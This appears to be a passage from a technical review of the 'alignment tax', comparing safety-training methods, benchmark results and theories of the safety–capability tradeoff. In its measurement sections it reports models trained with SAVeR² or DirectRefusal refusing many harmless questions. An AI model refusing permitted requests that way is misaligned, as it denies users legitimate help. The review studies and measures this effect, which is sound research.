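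The reference data were 200 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset about helpfulness, and 200 from HaluEval, a dataset about truthfulness. OGPSA therefore protects only two directions at a time in a model with billions of parameters. The experiments used Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (7B), trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or one followed by the other. The table shows some of the results for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5. Higher scores are better.

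| Method | Jailbreak resistance | Toxic requests refused | Instruction following | General knowledge | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| Plain safety training | 90.5 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 72.0 | 0.8 |
| With replay | 70.4 | 26.6 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 3.5 |
| OGPSA | 87.4 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 73.2 | 3.6 |

On these two tests, the model trained with OGPSA was slightly less safe than the one given plain safety training, but it recovered most of the lost instruction following. The replay baseline mixed 10,000 general examples with the 10,000 safety examples. OGPSA beat it on nine of the study's ten benchmarks and took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 4 hours 5 minutes for replay. However, the researchers tried only one replay ratio and did not test a tuned weighted sum. The replayed model also followed instructions worse than the model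 trained without replay, which suggests that the general data were a poor match for the model.

Sun and colleagues' summary figure averages the percentage changes from the starting model over the ten benchmarks, giving 39.1% for OGPSA and 33.9% for plain safety training. The starting score on short factual questions is so low that the difference between scores of 0.79 and 3.61 adds 8.5 points to this average, more than OGPSA's 5.2-point lead. They advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

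### NSPO

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents NSPO, a method that protects a layer's outputs instead of a loss. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply their input by a weight matrix W. NSPO runs general text through the starting model and records each such layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K, so the layer's outputs are WK.

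NSPO then looks for directions that the recorded inputs don't use, which are the eigenvectors of KKᵀ with an eigenvalue of zero. From these it builds a projection matrix P, and it multiplies the safety gradient G by P before each step. Since PK = 0,

(W − ηGP)K = WK

Suppose W is the single row (2, 3) and the only recorded input is (1, 0), which gives an output of 2. If the safety gradient is (4, 1), the projection leaves (0, 1), and a step of size 0.5 changes W to (2, 2.5). The output for (1, 0) is still 2, but the output for the unrecorded input (1, 1) falls from 5 to 4.5.

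For recorded text, this guarantee is stronger than a first-order one because it holds for any number of steps of any size. It also holds through the whole network, provided that NSPO projects the update to every weight that training changes. If the first layer's outputs don't change, neither do the second layer's inputs, and so on.

Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so NSPO treats those up to 0.0005 as zero. For fixed inputs, a layer's recorded outputs can then change by at most about 0.022 (the square root of 0.0005) times the size of the weight change.

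Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step doesn't raise the safety loss. To first order, the loss falls by η‖GP‖², which is zero if the projection removes the whole gradient. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they also say they prove that NSPO "preserves the model's original core capabilities". That proof covers layer outputs on the recorded text, which came from 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks. It doesn't cover a new mathematics problem whose inputs to a layer point partly in unrecorded directions.

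The measured results were nevertheless good. Niu and colleagues trained Llama 3 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (7B) with GRPO, using a safety classifier as the reward, and tested each on seven safety and seven capability benchmarks. The table shows some of the Qwen2.5 results. The first two columns give the share of harmful responses on two safety tests, so lower is better.

| Method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | Competition mathematics | Coding | Instruction following |
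|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8% | 41.9% | 74.8% | 24.1% | 94.4% |
| DPO-Mix | 18.7% | 41.5% | 74.4% | 25.6% | 93.6% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 74.6% | 24.4% | 95.2% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 37.2% | 22.2% | 76.0% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 75.1% | 24.1% | 94.3% |

W-DOOR, which trains on safe responses and unlearns harmful ones, achieved similar safety but halved the model's mathematics score. NSPO did lower instruction following on Llama 3, from 96.2% to 93.2%.

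The baselines did not include a tuned weighted sum or plain replay. DPO-Mix used a fixed half-and-half mixture of safety and helpfulness preferences, and BFPO trained on a mixture of safety and general data. The most informative comparison was with GRPO itself, which became safe but lost general ability without a KL penalty, and kept its ability but was much less safe with one. NSPO did well on both safety and general ability. But the KL penalty is one term of a weighted sum, and the experiments used only one coefficient for it, given as 0.1 in the main text and 0.001 in an appendix. A smaller nonzero coefficient might have given a better compromise.

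Developers using NSPO must also choose how to trade off safety against general ability. Recording more general text leaves fewer unused directions, and Niu and colleagues found that this preserved general ability better but made the model less safe. Lowering the eigenvalue cut-off had the same effect.

### When small steps add up

A step perpendicular to a loss's gradient can still change the loss, because the gradient changes along the way. Suppose safety improves as x rises, the capability loss is y + x², and training starts at (0, 0). The gradient of the capability loss there is (0, 1), so a projection method that protects capability can still move along x. One step of 0.01 raises the capability loss by only 0.0001. After 100 such steps, x is 1 and the capability loss has risen by 1, which is 10,000 times as much.

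SafeGrad begins with an extreme case of this problem. Before the first step, the model is identical to the original, so the KL loss and its gradient are both zero. There is no direction to protect, and the first step can only raise the safety loss or leave it unchanged.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, develop the curvature objection for a developer who fine-tunes a safe model on an unrelated task. They assume that safety is sensitive to only a few directions in parameter space and that the task's gradient g is at first nearly perpendicular to them. After training for a short time t with very small steps, the parameters have moved by approximately

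−tg + (t²/2)Hg

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task's loss. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second may not. If Hg has a component along them, the model drifts into them in proportion to t². Near the starting point the safety loss grows with the square of this drift, so Springer and colleagues conclude that it grows as t⁴. Under this law, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could make a gradual decline look sudden.

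The result about drift is sound, but the fourth-power law doesn't follow from it. The lower bound on the safety loss subtracts an error of order t³, which can exceed a t⁴ term when t is small. The law can also fail outright, for example with a safety loss of ½(m − v²)², for which m is the only sensitive direction at the starting point (0, 0). A task loss of −v − 2vm moves the model almost exactly along the curve m = v², so the model drifts into the sensitive direction as predicted, but the safety loss stays close to zero. Curvature can therefore break a first-order guarantee, but Springer and colleagues overstate this by calling the damage "structurally inevitable" under their conditions.

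Their experiments do not test the central mechanism. They found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, as they had assumed. They also fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much the weight changes overlapped with those directions. When they updated all the weights, the overlap separated most of the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones, but it did not when they used low-rank adapters. They did not measure the component of Hg along the sensitive directions, because that would take too much computation, and they did not test a projection method.

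### Updating the protected directions

A projection method can update its directions during training. Springer and colleagues limit their warning to projections that a developer doesn't continuously update. In the example with x and y, recomputing the capability gradient at each of the 100 steps makes the path follow the curve, so the capability loss rises by only about 0.005 instead of 1. But x reaches about 0.65 instead of 1, so safety improves less.

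SafeGrad recomputes its safety gradient at every step. OGPSA updates its reference directions every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 in DPO. Sun and colleagues also tested OGPSA with fixed directions. In supervised fine-tuning, this gave almost no protection on short factual questions: the score was 1.0 with fixed directions, 0.8 with plain safety training and 3.6 with updates. Instruction following was 58.0 with fixed directions and 63.0 with updates, while general knowledge was about the same (73.3 and 73.2). This is good evidence that directions go out of date, though it doesn't show that curvature coupling is the reason.

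The curvature objection applies less to NSPO, even though NSPO computes its directions only once. If the projection were exact, the outputs on recorded text would stay the same however far the weights moved. NSPO's main weaknesses are the eigenvalue cut-off and text that wasn't recorded.

Adam's rescaling can reverse the improvement from an MGDA step, and it can also break all three of these guarantees at first order. Updating the protected directions doesn't prevent this unless the developer also projects the step after Adam rescales it.

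### Abilities outside the list

A guarantee that particular losses won't rise is more specific than a guarantee of Pareto stationarity, which can hold at any level of safety or capability. A developer can name the protected tasks and check during training whether their losses have risen. But the guarantee doesn't cover other abilities, and experiments suggest that it is hard to predict which of them the model will retain.

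With only the helpfulness data as a reference, OGPSA scored 1.2 on short factual questions after supervised fine-tuning, barely above the 0.8 of plain safety training. With only the truthfulness data, it scored 3.7. It scored almost as high, 3.4, with 200 school mathematics problems, although they have little obvious connection to factual recall. Similarly, when Niu and colleagues recorded only mathematics text for NSPO, Qwen2.5's coding score did not fall.

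Answering harmless questions that sound dangerous is an important ability in safety training. XSTest is a benchmark designed to detect needless refusals, but Sun and colleagues used only its unsafe prompts. Their XSTest score therefore rises when a model refuses more, and a model that refused everything would get full marks. To protect this ability, a developer would need to include harmless questions of this kind in the reference data and test the model on others.

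The guarantees also don't determine how much safety training will achieve. To first order, an OGPSA step lowers the safety loss by η‖s̃‖², which ranges from zero to the full η‖s‖² of an unprojected step. Protecting another independent direction can reduce this amount but never increase it. Yet when Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with DPO, jailbreak resistance was 72.6 with OGPSA and 63.6 without it. The projection can't have made each step lower the training loss more to first order, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better generalisation to new prompts.

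## What have measurements of the alignment tax found?

Most studies measure the alignment tax as a capability score before safety training minus the score after it, usually averaged over a few benchmarks. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference but counts any gain as a tax of zero. Without that floor, published results range from a loss of about 40 points to a gain of a few points. Most of the recent results are for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

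### Two datasets, two taxes

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started from s1.1-32B, an existing reasoning model built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned all its weights for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every chain of thought is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, each response comes after a long chain of thought about the request.

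The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got an answer a classifier judged harmful.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% | |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% | |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% | 7.1 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% | 30.9 |

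Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety when safety training follows reasoning training. Their evidence for s1.1-32B is two safety-trained models, each trained on one dataset with one learning rate and one number of passes. DirectRefusal gave the safer model and SafeChain the more capable one, so neither dominates the other. But a third dataset or a different algorithm might have beaten both, so these results don't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. The researchers do note that their findings might not apply to reinforcement learning, which they did not try.

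The measured tax also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Compared with the original Qwen model, the SafeChain model scored 15.5 points higher on reasoning accuracy and was more harmful.

In one of their other experiments, safety training reduced capability without improving safety. After training on SafeChain, a model called LIMO-32B fell from 49.5% to 41.4% on the science test, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The starting model did better on both measures, so it dominates the safety-trained one. A reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only one point on the same test after this training, and its rate of harmful answers fell by 8.6 points. Huang and colleagues suspected that it lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples.

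### Smaller taxes in 2026

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed up this suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They hypothesized that a model's reasoning suffers when it trains on text unlike its own, so they asked the model to rewrite each chain of thought and refusal in its own words before training it on the results. If a rewrite ran too long or commented on the instructions, they kept the original.

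In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had the model write its safety examples from scratch. They put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and to refuse it. They filtered the responses with a safety classifier, then trained the model to give the remaining ones without the instruction. They also trained it on its own ordinary answers to harmless prompts.

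SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for features such as recognising harmful intent and giving a safe answer. It trains on mathematics, coding and general-knowledge problems at the same time. When the safety gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient, SAVeR² projects the conflicting component out of the safety gradient. This protects reasoning the way SafeGrad protects safety.

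| Starting model | Safety training | Capability before | Capability after | Tax | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 39.3 | 55.1% → 1.2% |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 57.8 | 48.7 | 9.1 | 55.1% → 1.9% |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten, with adapters | 57.8 | 59.2 | −1.4 | 55.1% → 4.7% |
| s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 36.7 | 55.1% → 40.0% |
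| s1.1-7B | R1-ACT, rewritten | 57.8 | 42.3 | 15.5 | 55.1% → 39.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | DirectRefusal, with adapters | 74.5 | 74.3 | 0.2 | 38.2% → 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | ThinkSafe, with adapters | 74.5 | 77.2 | −2.7 | 38.2% → 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 | 0.7 | 46.8% → 1.6% |

R1-ACT is another safety dataset, with examples in which the model assesses how harmful a request is before responding. The three studies used different tests, so only rows with the same starting model are comparable.

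The results hold across several model sizes. Across seven models, ThinkSafe's tax ranged from −3.5 to 1.0 points. SAVeR²'s tax was −1.5 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and −0.5 on a 14-billion-parameter model. The projection methods OGPSA and NSPO also kept most capability scores close to those of the starting model.

An average can hide a large loss on one test, however. On the 7-billion-parameter model, SAVeR² lowered the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.8% to 33.7%. The average fell by only 0.7 points, mainly because it spreads this loss over five tests. Small gains on three other tests offset less than half of the loss. A developer of a coding assistant would care more about the drop in the programming score than about the average. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the average rose although the general-knowledge score fell by 3.1 points.

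None of these capability averages includes needless refusals either. Sun and colleagues measured these refusals on three sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The starting 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7%, and SAVeR² raised this to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training data lowered it to 22.3%. The model in the table with a tax of 0.7 points appears to be the version that refused 47.7%, because the two have identical safety scores.

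Training on DirectRefusal also makes models refuse harmless questions. s1.1-7B answered all the harmless questions on XSTest before this training, but only about half afterward. On Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe raised the rate of needless refusals only from 0.8% to 2.8%, compared with 32.0% for DirectRefusal.

### Data, algorithm or base model?

DirectRefusal lowered scores by 39.3 points on s1.1-7B and by only 0.2 on Qwen3-4B. The starting model, the tests and the training algorithm all differed, so we can't attribute the gap to any one of them. Safety training also achieved less on Qwen3-4B. Harmful responses fell by only five points, and we should expect a small tax when training barely changes a model.

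Other comparisons better isolate the effect of the training data. Lee and colleagues generated safety examples with two models of similar size from different families, then trained each model on the other's examples. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on the other model's examples and 0.5 points when trained on its own. Xie and colleagues trained on 600 examples and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% with no rewritten examples to 66.4% when all were rewritten. But rewriting may also make DirectRefusal's one-sentence thoughts longer and more varied, so familiar wording may not be the only cause of the improvement.

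Unfamiliar text can evidently do a lot of damage to reasoning, but one result doesn't fit the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues measured the perplexity of STAR-1, a safety dataset whose reasoning comes from a larger model. Perplexity is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. With Qwen3-1.7B, it was 7.35 on STAR-1 and 1.55 on the model's own examples. Yet reasoning accuracy was slightly higher after training on STAR-1 (65.0%) than after training on the model's own examples (64.4%).

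The alignment tax also depends on the training algorithm. With the same rewritten DirectRefusal examples, s1.1-7B lost 9.1 points when all its weights were updated, but none when adapters were trained on a compressed copy of the model. Lee and colleagues also kept ThinkSafe's data but replaced its loss on harmless prompts with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. On Qwen3-0.6B, this improved both the average safety score and reasoning accuracy, so the new version dominated the original on those measures. They also trained this model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which made it safer while reasoning accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.7%. Huang and colleagues had left the case of reinforcement learning open, and this result shows that it can improve safety without a measured tax on at least one small model.

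SAVeR²'s gradient projection made only a modest difference. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8% on LiveCodeBench before training. After training, it scored 32.5% without projection and 33.7% with it, so projection recovered about a sixth of the loss. Projection helped more on mathematics, where it raised the score from 90.6% to 93.1%.

The base model's influence is harder to isolate. Lee and colleagues assume that their starting models still have safety knowledge from earlier training, which a model without such training may lack. Xie and colleagues found that training s1.1-7B on only ten DirectRefusal examples cut its harmful answers from 55.1% to 5.7%, which supports the idea that safety training can bring back existing behaviour. Restoring safety may therefore have a lower alignment tax than teaching it for the first time.

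The newer results show that some earlier models were not on the frontier. The rewritten version of R1-ACT did better than the original on all four reasoning tests and was at least as safe on all four safety tests, so it dominated the original. Both versions used the same base model and nearly the same data. The original DirectRefusal model lost 30 more points of reasoning than its rewritten version, but it was slightly safer, so the rewritten version doesn't dominate it. A model with a large tax can still be on the frontier if no model that is at least as safe has a smaller tax.

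Comparisons between papers are much less reliable. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, with the same learning rate and number of passes as Huang and colleagues. On the three reasoning tests that both groups used, the average tax was 16.5 points, compared with 30.9 in the earlier paper. The trained model scored 74.4% on one mathematics test in one study and 48.8% in the other. The scores differed even before this training, at 26.7% and 40.0% on AIME24, a competition test with only 30 problems. Differences in how the groups ran the tests probably explain some of these gaps. A new method may therefore be no better than an older one even if its tax is ten points below the figure in another paper.

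### Averaging weights

Some studies report the tax as a curve instead of a single difference. In an early example, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeatedly had OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, write several responses to each prompt and trained it on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. The size of the tax therefore depended on when training stopped.

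They then compared ways of reducing the tax, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and low-rank adapters. By varying each method's settings, they traced a curve of reward against ability. The best curve in nearly every comparison came from model averaging, which needs no further training:

θ = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Here θ_before and θ_after are the parameters before and after RLHF, and α is between 0 and 1. Each value of α gives a new model, so a developer can get many operating points from one training run. On two of three groups of tests, replaying pre-training data did worse than averaging the parameters, even with four times as much replayed data as RLHF data.

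When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first third of the network's layers, reward and benchmark scores both improved, so the original RLHF model was not on the frontier for those measures. They then used a different α for each third of the network and applied this to Zephyr-7B-β, a publicly released model. The resulting model did slightly better than the original on helpfulness, reading, common sense and translation. These were small models by later standards, and the reward combined helpfulness with harmlessness, so the curves don't show how much capability a model loses to reach a given level of safety. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that their method did not fully eliminate the tax.

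More recent models show a similar pattern. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) merged base models with their released instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning had lowered the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 42.4% to 39.8%. The best merge scored more than four points higher than the tuned version, which also put it above the base model. It was also better calibrated than the tuned version (its confidence matched its accuracy more closely).

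So the tuned model was not on the frontier for accuracy and calibration. It might still be on the frontier for safety and capability, because toxicity increased as the merged models got closer to the base model. Hu and colleagues warn developers to test any merged model for safety before using it.

### Plotting checkpoints

Another way to get several points with little compute is to test checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) tested six checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning and six from DPO. Both training runs were intended to make a small Qwen model give less weight to power as a value.

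They asked the model to judge actions in thousands of everyday scenarios before and after training, and measured how its support for ten values changed in each one. Their "tax" is high when the changes in different values are strongly correlated, whether or not those changes are desirable. It doesn't measure lost capability. Their formula could never give a tax below 1, because each value correlates perfectly with itself. The reported figures are between 0.09 and 0.16, so they presumably left those correlations out.

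The plot still shows that an earlier checkpoint dominated the last one in both runs. DPO's final model had a gain of 0.109 on the target value and a tax of 0.158, while the model from about a third of the way through training had a gain of 0.120 and a tax of 0.126. Someone who tested only the final models would have overestimated the tax that either method requires.

Chen and Shen drew a separate front for each method. If we combine the fronts, one of DPO's three Pareto optimal checkpoints is no longer optimal, because a checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning dominates it. Some of these differences may be noise, because the standard deviation of the tax in their prompting experiments was 0.01 to 0.02, about as large as many of the gaps between checkpoints.

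### Can the tax be negative?

The alignment tax can be negative by the before-and-after definition, as it was for ThinkSafe on Qwen3-4B (−2.7 points). Some alignment researchers make the broader claim that alignment work can make models more useful overall. Their main example is RLHF, which companies adopted widely because it made models better at following instructions as well as less toxic. They argue that such techniques are especially valuable because developers competing on capability would want to use them anyway.

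Critics reply that this changes the meaning of "tax". RLHF usually rewards helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and the reward for helpfulness could account for the whole gain. They define the tax by comparison with a model that had the same training without the safety objective.

In the GAPO experiment on Mistral-7B, the choice of baseline determined whether the tax was negative or positive. GAPO (with p = 1) raised the helpfulness score from 2.33 to 7.48 while also making the model more harmless, so the before-and-after tax was −5.15. But training on helpfulness alone raised the score to 9.52, so the tax measured against that model was 2.04.

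If the alignment tax is the capability gap between the most capable attainable model and the most capable safe one, it can't be negative, because the safe models are a subset of the attainable ones. So when safety training improves capability, the starting model was not the most capable one attainable.

SAVeR² is open to the critics' objection because it trains on reasoning problems alongside safety. Sun and colleagues compare each step with a step on the reasoning problems alone in their theory, but they calculate the taxes they report by comparing the final model with the starting one. Training on the reasoning problems alone might have produced a more capable model than SAVeR² did.

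The argument about incentives is weaker under the critics' definition but still applies. A developer whose model is far from the frontier may well adopt a technique that improves both safety and capability. But if the same computing budget would produce even more capability without the safety objective, the developer still has a commercial reason to leave that objective out.

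## Can the shape of the frontier be predicted before training?

Researchers can measure an alignment tax only after training at least one safe model. Young proposes a way to estimate it beforehand from the angle between two directions inside the starting model. If this worked, a developer could learn which abilities are at risk before paying for a training run.

### Safety and capability as directions

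Each layer of a language model turns text into a list of d numbers, called a representation, where d is the model's width. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, a unit vector v, and that shifting the representation along v makes the model safer. He cites earlier evidence that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses a request. A capability has its own unit vector c, which points in the direction that raises a capability score fastest.

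Safety training shifts the representation by a vector δ. To first order, the safety gain is ΔS = v·δ and the capability change is ΔC = c·δ. The length of δ can't exceed a budget B, which stands in for RLHF's KL penalty.

Only the part of δ in the plane of v and c matters. We can choose axes in that plane so that c = (1, 0) and v = (cos α, sin α), where α is the angle between the two directions. If δ = (x, y), then ΔC = x and ΔS = x cos α + y sin α. For a given capability change x, the safety gain is largest when y is as large as the budget allows, which is √(B² − x²). This gives Young's frontier:

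ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Both changes are in units of representation length. To convert them into benchmark points, a developer would also need to know how much each score rises per unit of length along its direction.

### Equal tax rates, opposite effects

Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of v's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. With one capability, the rate is cos² α.

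| Angle α | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at maximum safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +B |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87B | +0.5B |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87B | −0.5B |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −B |

The maximum safety gain is always B, which training reaches by using the whole budget along v. This also raises capability by 0.5B at 60° but lowers it by 0.5B at 120°. The tax rate is 0.25 in both cases because squaring the cosine removes its sign.

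Young says a rate of 1 means that "any safety gain requires capability loss". This is true at 180°, but at 0° the two directions are identical, so every safety gain brings an equal capability gain. A rate of 1 rules out only safety gains that leave every capability unchanged. Yet Young describes angles near 0° as the hardest case. He may have dangerous capabilities in mind, such as chemistry knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, where removing the danger means removing the knowledge. But if the safer direction reduces the capability, the angle in his formula is near 180°.

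The frontier formula keeps the sign of the cosine, and so does Young's corollary on a "negative tax", in which capability gains that agree with safety add to the safety gain. Reporting the cosine without squaring it would therefore fix the mistake. The sign also affects which points belong on the frontier. At 60°, a model with unchanged capability and a safety gain of 0.87B is not Pareto optimal, because the model with maximum safety dominates it.

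With several capabilities, the rate can also be misleading. Suppose v = (0, 1) and the capability directions are (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.17). The separate tax rates are 0 and 0.03, but the joint rate is 1 because the two capability directions together span the whole plane. Yet moving along v leaves the first capability unchanged and improves the second. To first order, a safety gain forces some capability to fall only if −v is a sum of the capability directions with non-negative coefficients, which means that some weighted average of v and the capability directions is zero. This is the condition for Pareto stationarity, applied to representations instead of parameters.

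The angle also depends on how we measure the budget. The KL divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a shift in each direction. Young instead limits the length of δ, and notes that his results carry over if we rescale the axes to account for F. But rescaling can turn agreement between safety and capability into conflict. If v = (0.8, 0.6) and c = (0.8, −0.6), the angle is 74°. If F is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the rescaled angle is 113°, and the safest model within the KL budget is less capable than the starting model.

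Young also applies the formula to two safety objectives and concludes that holding a capability fixed can improve the tradeoff between them. But the constraint can't improve the actual gains, because it doesn't make any new models attainable. For example, if two perpendicular safety directions have dot products of 0.6 and −0.6 with a capability direction, the largest equal gain on both is 0.71B with or without the constraint. Young's measure rises from 0.71 to 0.88 only because it divides each gain by the largest gain that the constraint allows.

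### Do wider models pay less?

Young predicts how the tax rate changes with width. He divides capabilities into those that overlap with safety because of the data or the task itself, and those that overlap only because the model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. Persuasive writing might belong to the first group, because persuasion and manipulation use the same skills.

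If the directions in the second group are random, the squared dot product of each with v averages 1/d. With m unrelated capabilities, the expected tax rate is approximately

τ₀ + m/d

where τ₀ is the irreducible part from the first group. For τ₀ = 0.05 and m = 100, the rate falls from 0.15 at a width of 1,024 to 0.06 at 8,192. If the number of unrelated capabilities grows in proportion to the width, the second term doesn't shrink.

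Young proposes testing this by plotting each task's tax against width across a family of models. A falling tax would indicate accidental overlap, which larger models can reduce, and a plateau would indicate a fundamental tradeoff. But a tax can fall for a while and still have an irreducible part. A plateau in the squared rate could also mean that safety and the task permanently help each other.

The accidental part is also very small for any single task. At a width of 4,096, the cosine between a random capability direction and v is typically about 1/64, so even maximum safety training would change that capability by only about 0.016B. So random crowding is unlikely to explain a large loss on one task.

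Earlier findings on scale are mixed. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cites one study in which RLHF reduced the capability of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved models with 13 and 52 billion. Another found a tax on Lambada that didn't depend on model size. Young's squared rate can't represent the improvement in the larger models because it is never negative. Canale's own experiments examine how much training Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters need to reach a safety target. They don't measure the resulting capability loss, so they don't test Young's prediction.

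### What existing results say about the angles

Young shows that his theory is consistent with several published results, including those for NSPO and model averaging, but doesn't count them as evidence. Any theory with a parameter that can be adjusted from full conflict to independence would fit them too. For example, he explains large losses in reasoning by proposing that reasoning shares machinery with safety, but doesn't measure the angle between them.

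No published study seems to have measured these angles before safety training and compared them with the capability losses afterwards, but *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports very unequal losses across tasks. After preference training, a 4-billion-parameter model stayed within five points of its starting score on an extraction task and lost little on a JSON task, but became much worse at a routing task. We would expect uneven losses if each task had its own angle, but many other theories predict them too.

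A large tax can't refute Young's theory, because the formula describes the best attainable models and a poor method can produce worse ones. When Xie and colleagues rewrote the DirectRefusal examples, the tax on s1.1-7B fell by 30 points, even though the starting model and its angles were the same. The angles might predict the smallest possible tax, but a developer couldn't have used them to choose which version of the examples to train on.

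The linear assumption is easier to check. If capability changes at a constant rate along a straight line between two models, a merged model should score between them. But Hu, Minixhofer and Collier's best merge of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 scored higher than both, so the assumption fails over that distance. It might still hold for smaller changes.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) raises doubts about whether safety has its own directions. It compares the main directions in which different kinds of fine-tuning change a model's weights. Helpful and harmful updates overlapped strongly, and in safety-tuned models the strongest overlap was between useful and safety-specific updates. Young's directions are in representations, not weights, so this isn't a direct test. If the same were true of representations, tax rates would be high. But overlap between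 subspaces has no sign, so we still wouldn't know whether safety and usefulness help or harm each other.

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) presents a rival theory that doesn't require angles. It analyses how the data affect the tradeoff when a developer fine-tunes a model that is already safe. The more the prompts in the new data overlap with those in the alignment data, the less safe the model becomes. A developer could estimate this overlap before training.

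### The Fisher-information account

Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, which they presented at the workshop ICML's *Continual Adaptation at Scale* (2026), also start from an aligned model. If fine-tuning changes its parameters by δ, the damage to alignment is approximately

½ δᵀF_A δ

where F_A is the Fisher information matrix for the alignment data, now computed for the parameters. Earlier in 2026, Springer and colleagues derived the same formula by assuming that the starting model is already optimal on those data. The gradient of the alignment loss is then zero, so there is no first-order term.

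The updates that cause damage of at most ε form an ellipsoid, which is narrow in the directions where alignment is sensitive. Batra and colleagues define the alignment tax as the task performance a developer loses by keeping updates inside this ellipsoid, and they derive a closed formula for it. This reverses Young's question, since the developer now gives up performance to keep existing safety while teaching the model something new.

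If task performance changes by g·δ, the largest improvement inside the ellipsoid is √(2ε gᵀF_A⁻¹g). For example, let g = (1, 1), let F_A be diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and let ε = 0.5. The best update is then about (0.01, 1.00), which improves the task by about 1.00. An update of the same length along g would improve it by about 1.41 but cause about 50 times as much damage to alignment. Staying within the limit therefore reduces the improvement by about 29%.

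Batra and colleagues tested the damage formula on Llama 3 (8B) with 30 tasks. Predicted and actual damage agreed closely (R² = 0.991, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is much stronger quantitative support than Young's theory has, but for a different kind of prediction. A developer can compute the ellipsoid before training, but predicting the damage from a particular run requires δ, which isn't known until the run finishes.

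### Steering a model without training it

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier theory in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* and tested the shape it predicts. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's representations while it answers, without changing its weights. The strength r is the length of that vector. They measured alignment as the probability of an aligned response minus the probability of a misaligned one, and helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer.

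For alignment, they assume that the final-layer shift separates good responses from bad ones. For helpfulness, they assume that the same shift affects the likely answers to unrelated questions at random. They then prove that

alignment ≥ tanh(a·r + arctanh A₀)
helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·k·(1 + b²r²/2))

where A₀ and P₀ are the values without steering, and a, b and k depend on the model and the question. The second bound holds with high probability, not with certainty. For small r, the first bound rises roughly in a straight line while the second falls with the square of r. The table uses A₀ = −0.5, P₀ = 0.8, a = 1 and b = 0.5.

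| Strength r | Alignment, at least | Helpfulness, at most (k = 1) | Helpfulness, at most (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
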